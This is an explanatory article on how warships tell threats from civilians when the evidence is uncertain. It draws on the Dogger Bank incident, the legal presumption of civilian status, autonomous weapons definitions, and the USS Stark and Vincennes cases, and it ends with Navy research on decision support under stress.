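# Telling threats from civilians when the evidence is unclear: naval misidentification and the limits of machine classification

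## How a threat is told from a civilian, and what the rules say about doubt

Combat identification means deciding whether a contact (a ship, boat or aircraft that a crew has detected but not yet identified) is friendly, hostile or neutral. Crews do this with radar, radio, cameras and their own eyes, often within minutes, and the decision to fire depends on the result. The laws of war and each state's orders govern how sure a crew must be before firing. On many warships, software now does part of the identification, and some weapons do all of it once someone has switched them on.

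The Dogger Bank incident is an early and unusually well-documented case of misidentification. On the night of 21–22 October 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, a Russian fleet bound for the Far East met about thirty British steam trawlers fishing in the North Sea. The Russians took them for Japanese torpedo boats and fired for ten to twelve minutes. They killed two fishermen, wounded six, sank one trawler, damaged five more and hit their own cruiser *Aurora*.

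Britain and Russia asked a commission of five admirals to investigate. Their 1905 report appears in the U.S. State Department's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1905). All five agreed that the trawlers had committed no hostile act. A majority found that no torpedo boat was nearby, that opening fire was not justifiable, and that the Russian commander, Admiral Rozhestvensky, was responsible. The Russian member dissented. Yet the majority thought the admiral's standing orders were reasonable in wartime, and the commissioners declared that their findings cast no discredit on his ability or humanity. Russia paid Britain about $300,000, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*.

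The mistake developed over several hours. Russian agents had repeatedly warned of torpedo boats, and a transport captain reported seeing four. At 8.45 in the evening the *Kamchatka*, a transport that engine trouble had left miles behind, radioed that torpedo boats were attacking it on all sides. Its crew had in fact opened fire on a Swedish vessel and some other unknown ships. Rozhestvensky estimated that the attackers could catch him at about one in the morning. Around that time his officers saw a green rocket, the fishing fleet's signal to trawl on the starboard tack, and then an unlit vessel about two nautical miles away that seemed to be heading for them. In the searchlight beam the lookouts thought they recognised a torpedo boat at speed. A torpedo boat could have covered the distance in about five minutes. The commissioners suspected that the vessel may have been the *Aurora*, seen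 from astern.

Shortly before, another Russian division under Admiral Fölkersam had passed the same trawlers. He put his searchlight on the nearest ones at close range, saw that they were fishing boats and steamed on. Rozhestvensky learned of this only afterwards.

### What a ship can learn about a contact

A modern crew has far more to go on than night glasses, but much of the equipment is better at showing where a contact is than what it is. Radar sends out radio pulses and uses their echoes to find a contact's range and bearing. A computer joins successive echoes into a track, which gives course and speed, and some radars also measure height. A track doesn't show nationality or purpose. On radar, a skiff full of nets looks like one full of explosives if they are the same size and move the same way. Small wooden or fibreglass boats reflect so weakly that they can disappear among the echoes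 from waves.

Receivers can also pick up the contact's own transmissions. A radar's frequency and pulse pattern often reveal its type, which narrows down the ships or aircraft that could be carrying it. This works best against specialised military equipment. But warships also carry ordinary commercial navigation radars, and opposing navies sometimes buy the same sets. The method also cannot identify a contact that is not transmitting.

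Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that a cooperating aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Military modes encrypt the exchange, so a valid reply is strong evidence of a friend. Airliners reply in the open modes that air traffic controllers use, but military aircraft can too, so a civil reply is weak evidence that an aircraft is civilian. IFF can never confirm a foe, because the lack of a reply may mean an enemy, a broken transponder, a friendly crew with the wrong encryption key, or a light aircraft with no transponder.

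International rules require larger merchant ships to carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts a vessel's name, position, course and speed. Warships and most small fishing boats are exempt. The crew enters much of the data and can turn the system off, so a ship can easily hide or falsify its identity. A craft's transponder signal can also contradict its appearance. Just Security's analysis of a US strike on an alleged drug boat in September 2025 described reports that the attacking aircraft had no military markings and carried its weapons internally, while its transponder broadcast a military identity. Anyone with the right receiver could have identified the aircraft as military, but the people in the boat could judge it only by sight.

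For small boats, sight is still the best evidence. A crew can look at the shape of the hull, whether there are nets on deck, how many people are aboard and what they are holding. This requires light, clear air and short range, and a nervous captain wants to avoid short range. At Dogger Bank, Fölkersam used his searchlights close in, while Rozhestvensky's lookouts used theirs at two miles and already expected torpedo boats. A crew can also ask a boat by radio to identify itself. But an attacker can claim to be a fisherman, and a fisherman may have his radio off, be on another channel or not speak the language.

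The strength of a clue depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears with threats than with harmless contacts. A missing IFF reply from a fishing boat has a ratio close to one, because hardly any boat carries the equipment, so it should not change a crew's assessment. A boat heading straight for a warship is stronger evidence of a threat in open ocean than in a crowded strait. A crew can add clues together only if they are independent. The clues at Dogger Bank were not, because the *Kamchatka*'s false report did much to make a rocket and a dark hull look like confirmation.

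A crew can raise a false alarm by treating a harmless contact as a threat, or miss a threat by treating it as harmless. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls the false belief behind a miss the most significant danger to the combatant who holds it, because an enemy taken for a civilian can use the opening to attack. For the people aboard a trawler mistaken for a threat, the false alarm is more dangerous. A captain who demands more evidence before firing gets fewer false alarms but more misses, and only better evidence reduces both. When real threats are rare, most alarms can be false even if the identifier is accurate.

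### Attack by status and defence against conduct

Law and orders give a crew two separate grounds for firing. The first is combatant status, which makes a person or object a lawful target because of what it is rather than what it is doing. In an armed conflict, an enemy warship is a lawful target even at anchor, in retreat or with most of its crew asleep. If a Japanese torpedo boat had been on the Dogger Bank, the Russians could lawfully have sunk it without waiting to see what it did.

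Status is easiest to establish for regular forces. Members of an armed group may wear no uniform and live among civilians, so states have to infer membership from things such as the functions a person performs, as the Reiss Center on Law and Security explains. Civilians are immune from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025) adds that a government cannot enlarge the class of lawful targets by calling people terrorists or traffickers. The rule still permits attacks that most soldiers would not want to carry out. Devitt retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US soldier, about an Afghan girl herding goats who circled his sniper team and radioed its position to the Taliban. Scharre's team did not shoot her, but a weapon programmed only with the law might have.

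The second ground is self-defence, which depends on the contact's conduct. A hostile act is an attack under way, and hostile intent is evidence that one is imminent. In US practice, either permits a commander to use force, in peace or in war, whatever flag the contact flies. Rozhestvensky's standing orders already applied this kind of test. The officer of the watch could open fire on his own initiative in an "evident and imminent" torpedo attack from ahead, but had to consult his captain if the attack came from any other direction.

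Hostile intent is much harder to judge than a hostile act, because a crew must predict what strangers are about to do, mostly from how they move. Signs of hostile intent include a closing course, high speed, uncovered weapons, a radar of the type that aims missiles, and disregard of warnings. Under US rules, an "imminent" threat need not be "immediate", which gives a crew time to act but also means they can see a threat where there is none. Crews try to become more certain through escalation of force, a sequence of steps from hailing to lethal fire meant to turn a contact away or reveal its intent.

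The first ground does not apply on peacetime patrol. According to *U.S. Strikes Three Boats in the Pacific* (2025), international law sharply limits when states may use lethal force outside a recognised armed conflict. A navy that meets suspected smugglers can stop, board and arrest them, and it can shoot to protect life, but it may not attack them on sight as it could an enemy. Whether a ship may attack therefore depends largely on whether a war exists, and its sensors cannot determine that.

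Rules of engagement are a state's orders to its forces on when, against whom and how they may use force. They may be stricter than the law. For attacks based on a target's status, they usually require positive identification, meaning a stated degree of certainty about the target. US troops in Iraq carried a card that set this at "reasonable certainty", and the US government has used "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes. In self-defence, the crew must be sure which contact is attacking but need not know whose it is.

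### The rule of doubt, ashore and afloat

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, binds more than 170 states, though not the United States. Under article 50(1), anyone whose status is uncertain "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. When in doubt, an attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. Article 57 requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military, and to call off the attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not.

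On the usual reading of article 49(3), the protocol's detailed rules on attacks apply to naval warfare only where it may harm civilians or civilian objects on land. For a warship facing a boat, article 57(4) adds a looser duty to take "all reasonable precautions". Article 52(3) also leaves out objects that are not ordinarily devoted solely to civilian purposes, such as means of transport. The San Remo Manual of 1994, a restatement of naval law by an international group of experts, fills part of this gap. An attacker who doubts whether a vessel exempt from attack is contributing to military action should presume that it is not. The manual is influential among navies but is not a treaty.

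The San Remo Manual lists small coastal fishing boats as exempt vessels, but their protection is much older. In 1900, in the *Paquete Habana* case, the US Supreme Court held that the Navy had unlawfully seized two Cuban fishing smacks during the war with Spain, because long custom exempted such boats from capture. Hague Convention XI of 1907 put the exemption into a treaty and withdrew it from boats that take any part in hostilities. Under the Manual, the crew must also be innocently employed, submit to identification, keep out of the way of warships and obey orders to stop or move. The duty to obey assumes that the fishermen have heard and understood the order. The exemption does not cover deep-sea fleets, so it probably would not have applied to the Hull trawlers, but the law protected them as neutral merchant vessels doing nothing hostile.

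### The American dispute

For decades the US military rejected any presumption of civilian status. *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* (James Schoettler, Articles of War, 2024) quotes a 1985 study in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that enemies could use such a rule to support war-crimes charges against captured Americans, and that guerrillas would use it to protect themselves. The Department of Defense kept that view in the first edition of its Law of War Manual (2015), arguing that a presumption might require more certainty than is possible in war and might encourage defenders to mix with civilians.

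In July 2023 the department reversed its position. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) sets out the old and new wording side by side. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. They may still attack despite some doubt, provided they act in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target and try to reduce the risk to civilians. Good faith means an "honest and genuine belief", and no fixed standard of proof applies. Speculation is not enough, so a man is not a target merely because he is of military age. The listed ways of checking include summoning a vessel to stop and watching how it reacts.

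Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, criticized the change in *2023 DoD Manual Revision – The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (Articles of War, 2023). They point out that the protocol's negotiators deliberately replaced "presumed" with "considered" in article 50(1), partly so that an ordinary soldier could understand it. They argue that the treaty rule applies only when the signs about a target are mixed, whereas the new American text has soldiers start by treating everything as civilian and then disprove it. They expect the new text to make soldiers hesitate under fire and give adversaries new material for propaganda. They also regard the rule's status in customary law (the law that binds states through consistent practice, without a treaty) as unsettled.

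Michael Schmitt, also at West Point, defended the revision in *2023 DoD Manual Revision – Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023). He argues that attackers have always had to conclude that a target is military, and that whether this is called a presumption matters less than the point at which uncertainty becomes too great to attack. He concedes that there is a risk of over-caution but trusts training to limit it.

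The two camps are closer than their tone suggests. Both accept attacks despite some doubt, and both rule out guesswork. They disagree about how to treat a contact when nothing is known about it. The 2023 text treats it as civilian until some information indicates otherwise, while Nasu and Watts would apply that rule only once there is a reason for doubt. On land this difference may matter only to lawyers, but at sea bare radar tracks are common, and a programmer has to give an unclassified track some default value, which the 2023 text supplies.

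### How sure is sure enough

Lawyers decline to put a number on how much doubt should rule out an attack. In the *Galić* judgment of 2003, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable, on the information available, to believe that the person is a combatant. In 2016 Schmitt and two colleagues came closer to a figure, proposing that the presumption of civilian status should hold where the preponderance of evidence points to a civilian, or where the officer is not "fairly confident" of a lawful target. Britain recognises the duty to presume civilian status only in cases of "substantial doubt". In Part I of *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns*, published by Articles of War, a military lawyer with combat experience complained that the Pentagon had imposed a presumption without a precise standard for overcoming it.

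Schmitt thinks the tolerable doubt should vary with the stakes rather than be set by a single threshold. An attacker may accept more uncertainty as the target's potential value rises, and less as the number of civilians a mistake would kill rises. The attacker should discount the target's value by the chance that the identification is wrong, that the weapon will fail, and that destroying the target will not achieve its purpose. Under Norway's military manual, attackers similarly weigh doubt against the consequences of not attacking. William Boothby, a writer on targeting law whom Nasu and Watts quote, goes further and holds that when defending against surprise attack, an object's dubious character "may well be sufficient" to justify attacking it.

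The sliding scale describes how commanders think, and it is hard to see what else would work, but it doesn't test whether a commander has judged the stakes correctly. False reports had convinced Rozhestvensky that his battleships were in mortal danger, which on this reasoning entitled him to fire on weaker evidence. The majority of the commissioners found the firing unjustified because there turned out to be no torpedo boats. A modern reviewer would ask what he knew and what he could have checked. Fölkersam had shown that a check at close range was possible, though he had not spent the evening expecting an attack at one o'clock.

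A rule about doubt also has no effect when attackers feel no doubt. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an airstrike that the US military's initial assessment attributed to its own forces hit a primary school in Minab and killed at least 175 people. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, gives the reported explanation that officers had drawn up the coordinates from outdated intelligence, and that the building had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base until it was walled off in 2016. If that account holds, the planners were confident in information that was ten years out of date, and the relevant duty is the duty to verify in article 57.

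In April 2026, Kumar still treated the 2023 text as the Pentagon's current guidance, but most of the people who helped apply it had gone. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian-protection staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, and that Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, kept one of its sixteen civilian-protection staff. The command had warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". In April 2026, a senior official proposed restoring 70 posts.

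### When a machine does the identifying

How far these duties apply to software depends on what the software does. A decision-support system advises a person, who decides whether to use force. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A supervised weapon attacks on its own while an operator watches and can stop it. The US definition counts it as autonomous because it needs no further input to fire, although everyday speech places it between the other two, as Lundgren and Wood (2026) explain in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They note that the definition also covers decades-old missile interceptors and even landmines. Britain long used a far narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent", and could therefore state that it had no such weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's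 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds that there is still no agreement on the term.

The labels describe who can act, but they are a poor guide to who is really judging. An operator with three seconds to veto a supervised weapon may contribute less than an analyst who reads a recommendation and checks it against the pictures, though an analyst who approves every recommendation contributes almost nothing. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* responds to the American finding that human error caused the strike by arguing that planners' errors are hard to separate from the software that shapes what they see.

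The American rule of doubt is harder to apply when a weapon picks its own target. The rule requires an honest belief that this particular person or object is a military objective, and no one is there to form that belief at the moment of attack. The commander has to form it in advance, about a whole class of contacts, based on how accurately the machine tells them apart. That accuracy can change during a mission. Devitt describes a drone that normally confirms a target with its own image classifier, a human operator and outside intelligence. If jamming cuts its communications, only the classifier is left. There may then be too little justification for an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw.

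## USS Stark and USS Vincennes: holding fire and firing in error, 1987–1988

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles into the American frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf. The attack killed 37 sailors and wounded 21 (Crane, 2019, *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*). The ship never fired in its own defence. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The Navy's investigator linked this false alarm to the earlier missed threat, listing the attack on the *Stark* among the *Vincennes* captain's reasons for firing.

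### The ship that held fire

The *Stark*'s crew had plenty of warning. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, an American AWACS radar aircraft reported the Mirage at 8 p.m. over a data link that ran through a destroyer in port at Bahrain. Ten minutes later the frigate's crew were talking to the AWACS directly. They had been correctly told that the aircraft was an Iraqi Mirage, but they misjudged the pilot's intent. Iraqi aircraft often flew over the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran, and Iraq was not fighting the United States, so a Mirage on its own was weak evidence of an attack on an American ship.

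The Iraqi pilot seems to have made a mistake too. Iran had declared part of the Gulf off limits to foreign ships, and Iraq regarded any ship inside that zone as hostile. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the pilot felt sure his target was inside the zone, while American tracking data put the frigate 10 to 15 nautical miles outside it. Iraq's rule let a pilot judge whether a ship was hostile by its position, so he had no second check if he got the position wrong.

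Rear Admiral Grant Sharp led the U.S. Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Attack on the USS Stark* (1987), and the House Armed Services Committee held its own inquiry. The U.S. Naval Institute trusts Sharp's investigation more, because he cross-examined everyone involved while the committee interviewed only enlisted sailors. The ship's captain, Glenn Brindel, and his weapons officer received reprimands and had to leave the Navy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers*.

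At first the Navy said that its ships were on heightened alert but that its rules of engagement had not changed. "We are not out here to shoot down aircraft indiscriminately," Admiral Bernsen told reporters within days of the attack (The Press, *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident*, 1987).

The United States revised its rules of engagement after the attack on the *Stark*. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the change in his covering letter to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry into the *Vincennes* shootdown. Crowe wrote that the new rules "clarified" commanders' authority to act on hostile intent, that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at, and that they had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their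 people. In September 1987 the United States also issued a notice telling pilots over the Gulf to listen on the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves to warships.

Some of the wording that mattered in 1988 predated the *Stark* attack. A September 1986 supplement to the force's orders called suicide attack the most serious threat and predicted that it would come from a craft that seemed to be operating normally "up to the point of attack". Taken literally, this meant that normal behaviour was no evidence that a craft was harmless. The rules required positive identification before a ship declared an aircraft hostile, but exempted any aircraft that showed hostile intent. A separate instruction had crews label every air track out of Iran "unknown assumed enemy", the reverse of the default that the Pentagon's law-of-war manual adopted in 2023. The written rules therefore changed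 only partly after the *Stark* attack. Captains in the Gulf also knew that Brindel had lost his career by waiting, and this probably affected how they read the rules.

### Seven minutes on 3 July 1988

Accounts of the shootdown use at least four different clocks. Fogarty used Greenwich time, with take-off at 06:47 and the missile impact at 06:54. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a master's thesis from the Naval Postgraduate School, notes that Iranian time was three and a half hours ahead. That puts the impact at 10:24, the time given in *The Vicennes incident*, a later article on the same dispute. But Dotterway's own overview gives 10:54, four hours ahead of Greenwich. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, puts take-off at 09:47, three hours ahead. All times below are in Greenwich time.

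When the Airbus took off, the cruiser *Vincennes* was already in a gun battle. That morning the crew of the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* had seen thirteen Iranian Revolutionary Guard gunboats near merchant ships, and a helicopter from the *Vincennes* went to look. At 06:15 the helicopter's crew reported that a boat had fired on them. Captain Will Rogers took both ships north at high speed. Two of the boats turned towards them, he asked for permission to engage, and at 06:43 he opened fire. Seven minutes later the forward gun jammed with a round in the barrel. The crew turned the ship sharply at 30 knots to aim the rear gun, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles in the combat information centre, where the crew worked the radars and weapons.

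The cruiser's combat system, Aegis, recorded its radar measurements and what most of its operators entered. The table lists the radar measurements published by the U.S. Department of Defense alongside what the crew were doing.

| Time (GMT) | Recorded range and altitude | Aboard the *Vincennes* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, 900 ft | Radar picks up an aircraft over the runway at Bandar Abbas |
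| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 ft | The identification supervisor looks at the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | 40 miles, 4,000 ft | First radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | The supervisor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14; the forward gun jams |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | Rogers reports that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; his admiral agrees but wants a warning first |
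| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 ft | Rogers holds fire and orders a fire-control radar onto the aircraft |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, 11,000 ft | Reports of a descent reach Rogers; he decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | Rogers turns the firing key at 06:54:05; the missiles hit at 06:54:43 |

The F-14 label came from a radio reply that the Airbus almost certainly did not send. Its transponder answered throughout in Mode III, which civil and military aircraft share, with the code its control tower had assigned. At 06:50 the identification supervisor reported a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered a query meant for the Airbus. The supervisor had selected the airliner's symbol on his screen as the plane left the runway and kept it selected for almost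 90 seconds. The symbol moved with the aircraft, but the range at which the system picked up IFF replies stayed the same until someone changed it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that morning also let radio waves travel unusually far along the sea surface.

The ship received the Mode II reply once, though the Aegis tapes contain none from the airliner. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data around the ship, repeated the query and got only Mode III. By then, an operator had tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screen, and an officer had reported an F-14 to the admiral in Bahrain. After that, anyone who thought it wasn't an F-14 had to make the case. One officer said "possible COMAIR" (a commercial aircraft) as he watched it climb, and Rogers acknowledged the remark.

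The airline schedules in the room should have helped the crew identify Flight 655, which flew every Sunday and Tuesday. It was Sunday, 3 July, but the flight was 27 minutes late. In Fogarty's account, the identification supervisor checked the schedule himself. Cox writes that the anti-air warfare coordinator sent a sailor to check, and that the sailor found no such flight. He blames the dark room, the change of time zone and the delay. A timetable lists planned departures, and airliners are often late, so finding no flight listed for a given time is weak evidence that an aircraft is not an airliner.

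The summary of the U.S. Department of Defense report lists nine unanswered warnings from the ship, five on the military distress frequency and four on the international civil one. Cox counts seven and three, and the Secretary of Defense, Frank Carlucci, spoke of twelve in all. On either breakdown, more than half went out on the military frequency, where the Navy's own arrival briefing told crews not to expect a reply from commercial aircraft. Fogarty thought the pilot probably wasn't monitoring the civil distress channel either, because he was climbing out and talking to two control centres. The ship could not easily join those conversations, because it kept its one suitable radio on the distress frequency and retuning it could take an hour. The warnings were also poorly worded. They gave a course, speed and altitude but never told a particular pilot, in terms he would recognise, that he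 was the one being warned.

An attacking F-14 would have stayed silent, but a busy airliner quite probably would have too, so silence was weak evidence of an attack, with a likelihood ratio not far above one. The same applies to a lack of reaction to fire-control radar. A fighter pilot's warning receiver detects the radar, but airliners carry no such receiver, and the Navy expected no reaction from them. Complying with a challenge could also be dangerous. On 8 June, the frigate USS *Halyburton* had challenged a British Airways flight approaching Dubai. The pilot turned as ordered and nearly hit another airliner.

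Rogers waited longer than he had to. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held fire past that point because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals of the kind an F-14 might. He wanted to engage before it came much closer than 10 miles, where his own missiles became less effective. By then it would also be within range to use the Maverick missiles that Iranian fighters carried. At about 380 knots, an aircraft covers the 10 miles between those points in roughly a minute and a half. During that time, the coordinator used every gap on the internal voice circuit to call out that the contact was descending and speeding up, although it was climbing steadily through 11,000 feet.

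About 18 miles to the north-east, the frigate USS *Sides* was tracking the same aircraft. Its crew had heard the F-14 report over the radio, and they also warned the aircraft and locked a radar onto it. Two of its operators thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims, and another man remembered growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft. Commander David Carlson judged that it was no threat to his ship because it was climbing, it was emitting no signals typical of an F-14, and he doubted that an F-14 could do much against a ship. He turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. According to Cox, Carlson assumed that the Aegis cruiser had better information and did not pass on his assessment.

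Carlson's reading is the best evidence that the available signs supported the right answer. But he was in an easier position, because nobody was shooting at him and the aircraft was crossing in front of the *Sides*. From the *Vincennes*, it stayed on a constant bearing as the range shrank, as it would before a collision or in an attack. Fölkersam had a similar advantage over Rozhestvensky at the Dogger Bank.

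### Why the crew believed it was descending

Fogarty could not reconcile the tapes with the witnesses' accounts, so he consulted Navy medical specialists. With their help he concluded that stress, fixation on a task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major part. He wrote that after the Mode II report, the coordinator appeared to have distorted the data to fit a scenario he already believed in, which Fogarty's report called "scenario fulfillment". The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas in late June, and they had flown every day since. Intelligence had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and Iranian fighters had taken off during a sea battle in April. In the month before the shootdown, American ships had challenged aircraft 150 times, and 125 of those challenges were to Iranian military planes and only two to airliners.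 A crew that had just challenged an aircraft would therefore expect it to be military, even though attackers were very rare compared with the thousand or more airliners that crossed the Gulf each week.

General George Crist, who headed Central Command, traced how the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending reached Captain Rogers. The coordinator took it on himself to keep everyone informed in case the gunboats distracted them, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The officer advising Rogers on the air picture did not look at the true altitude, which was on the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. Three other watchstanders backed up the coordinator, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that view independently, since they shared a voice circuit on which he was shouting that the aircraft was coming down.

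Rogers has never accepted this explanation. Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, quotes a medical team's report, printed in Rogers's memoir, which found it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced on the equipment, would misread their displays in the same way. The team spent three days with the captain and crew and recommended no changes. In October 1988 five psychologists, appearing before the House Armed Services Committee on behalf of the American Psychological Association, instead attributed the accident to predictable failures of judgement under stress, made worse by complex technology. They had read the official report and its endorsements but, unlike the medical team, had not examined the crew.

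The main rival explanation is that a reused track number led the crew to report another aircraft's speed and descent as the airliner's. Ships sharing a naval data link refer to each track by a four-digit number. The *Vincennes* first labelled the airliner 4474, while the *Sides* reported it as 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks and adopted the second number without alerting the operators, which freed 4474 for reuse. The destroyer *Spruance* then gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft descending over the Gulf of Oman, more than a hundred miles away, and a British ship, HMS *Manchester*, relayed that track into the network the *Vincennes* was using. According to Rogers, he asked "What is 4474 doing?" when the airliner was about 20 miles away, and someone typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, then read him the A-6's speed and descent.

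The tapes confirm part of this story. At 06:52 an operator at a fire-control console called up track 4474 for five seconds and would have seen an aircraft at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Several witnesses later remembered the contact doing 445 or 450 knots, when the Airbus was doing about 380, and the A-6 is the most likely source of that figure. Dotterway plotted the recorded data and showed that the 4474 reading does not belong with the rest. Without it, the airliner's altitude and range fall almost exactly on a straight line (a correlation of −0.997, against −0.293 with it included). This establishes that the data included two aircraft, but not that anyone read the wrong one to the captain, because nobody recorded the ship's internal voice circuits.

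The number mix-up could have suggested a descending aircraft, but it is hard to see how it produced the coordinator's last reports. Aegis dropped the A-6 about 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, and the coordinator kept reporting a descent until the missiles were launched. Fogarty suggested that the coordinator may instead have called out shrinking ranges that listeners took for altitudes, or misread one column of his display as the other. Some of the five witnesses may also have seen a real descent and misremembered when it happened, which weakens the argument from their testimony a good deal. A supervisor remembered 7,800 feet at six miles, and the Airbus did pass through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

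These explanations are compatible. A crew that already expects an F-14 is less likely to question a wrong number, which in turn gives them more reason to expect an attack. Stress alone is a weak explanation because it would fit almost any mistake made in battle.

### How much the mistakes mattered

Fogarty's superiors disagreed about the effect of the false altitude. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought the report was unlikely to have changed the outcome, because it reached Rogers only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided and an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still have attacked. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

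Crowe also argued that the F-14 label was not critical. Without it, the track would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. He dismissed the other signs that the aircraft was civilian, arguing that an attacker might use a civil IFF code or fly in an airway as camouflage. These points are true, but Crowe used them to give the clues almost no weight. Nearly every airliner flies in an airway with a civil code, and only some attackers do, so both clues should have made an attack seem less likely. He gave full weight to signs that an airliner from Bandar Abbas would also show, such as taking off from a shared civil and military airfield and flying a course that happened to lead over the ship.

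If Crowe was right about what the captain had to do, the identification errors matter less and the rules of engagement look much worse. Those rules would have allowed a ship to shoot down an airliner that its crew had never positively identified, because it came from Iran, kept approaching and did not answer. Fogarty recommended no change to the rules, but Crist ordered a correction to the instruction that labelled all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies.

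Crowe declared that Aegis had "performed as designed", but he asked for changes to its display. The four large screens in front of the captain could show a contact's position, course and speed but not its altitude in real time. To see whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare successive figures on a small numerical readout. Rogers was using his own screen to follow the gunboats and relied on what people told him about the aircraft. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether a contact was ascending or descending, and Fogarty wanted the IFF device to follow the selected track automatically. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Carlucci also planned psychological testing for Aegis operators. These changes closely matched the known failures, but they would have done less for a captain who was too busy with gunboats to study any air display.

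Some fellow officers thought Rogers had put himself in that position. Cox writes that the ship was nicknamed "robo-cruiser" and that Rogers repeatedly lobbied for a more active role. That morning he took the *Vincennes* 50 miles off its assigned station, and the destroyer squadron's commander countermanded the move. When the helicopter reported taking fire, Rogers turned around and followed the gunboats into Iranian territorial waters, against standing orders. Cox thinks the ten rounds fired ahead of the helicopter were probably a warning. The admiral who approved the *Vincennes*'s gunfire did not know where the ship was. Crowe told the press that it had been in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong, and the Navy at first withheld its true position. Roberts recounts that two reporters, John Barry and Roger Charles, cited this in *Newsweek* in 1992 when they accused the Navy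 of a cover-up.

Fogarty took the surface fight as given, asked whether Rogers had acted prudently within it, and found no negligence. That finding is defensible if the review starts at 06:50, but most of the pressure on Rogers came from a battle he had some choice about joining. Before then, he had also moved his most trusted air-defence officer to a seat beside him to handle radio communication with headquarters. An officer who had not finished qualifying took over the anti-air coordinator's console. Crist thought this removed a second check on what the operators were reporting. The tapes show that in the last minute the coordinator repeatedly pressed the assign and engage buttons, while the console kept returning the same prompt to select a weapon.

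Nobody on the *Vincennes* was disciplined, and Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour. The Navy had ended Brindel's career over a missed threat, although the *Vincennes*'s false alarm killed almost eight times as many people. There are legal reasons for treating the cases differently, since a captain has a duty to defend his own crew. Even so, any officer comparing the two outcomes could conclude that firing in error was less risky for his career than failing to fire at a real threat.

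### Research on decisions under stress

Both Fogarty and Crist had asked for studies of stress in combat information centres, and around 1990 the Navy began a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). Researchers in Orlando worked on training and a group in San Diego on displays. The San Diego group started from the idea that experienced officers recognise a situation as a familiar type or, when it fits no type, build a story that accounts for the evidence. In this view, they rarely compare a list of options. The group designed its screens to support both recognition and story-building. One window plotted a contact's altitude against its range over time, so that officers could see at a glance whether it was climbing. Another showed the evidence for and against each interpretation of the contact, including the assumptions an officer had to make to keep believing it.

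Kelly, Morrison and Hutchins tested the prototype in *Impact of Naturalistic Decision Support on Tactical Situation Awareness* (1996). Eight teams of experienced naval officers worked through simulated peacekeeping scenarios in crowded coastal waters, using either their existing displays or those displays plus the prototype. With the prototype, they spent less time talking to clarify the situation, picked out more of the critical contacts early and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

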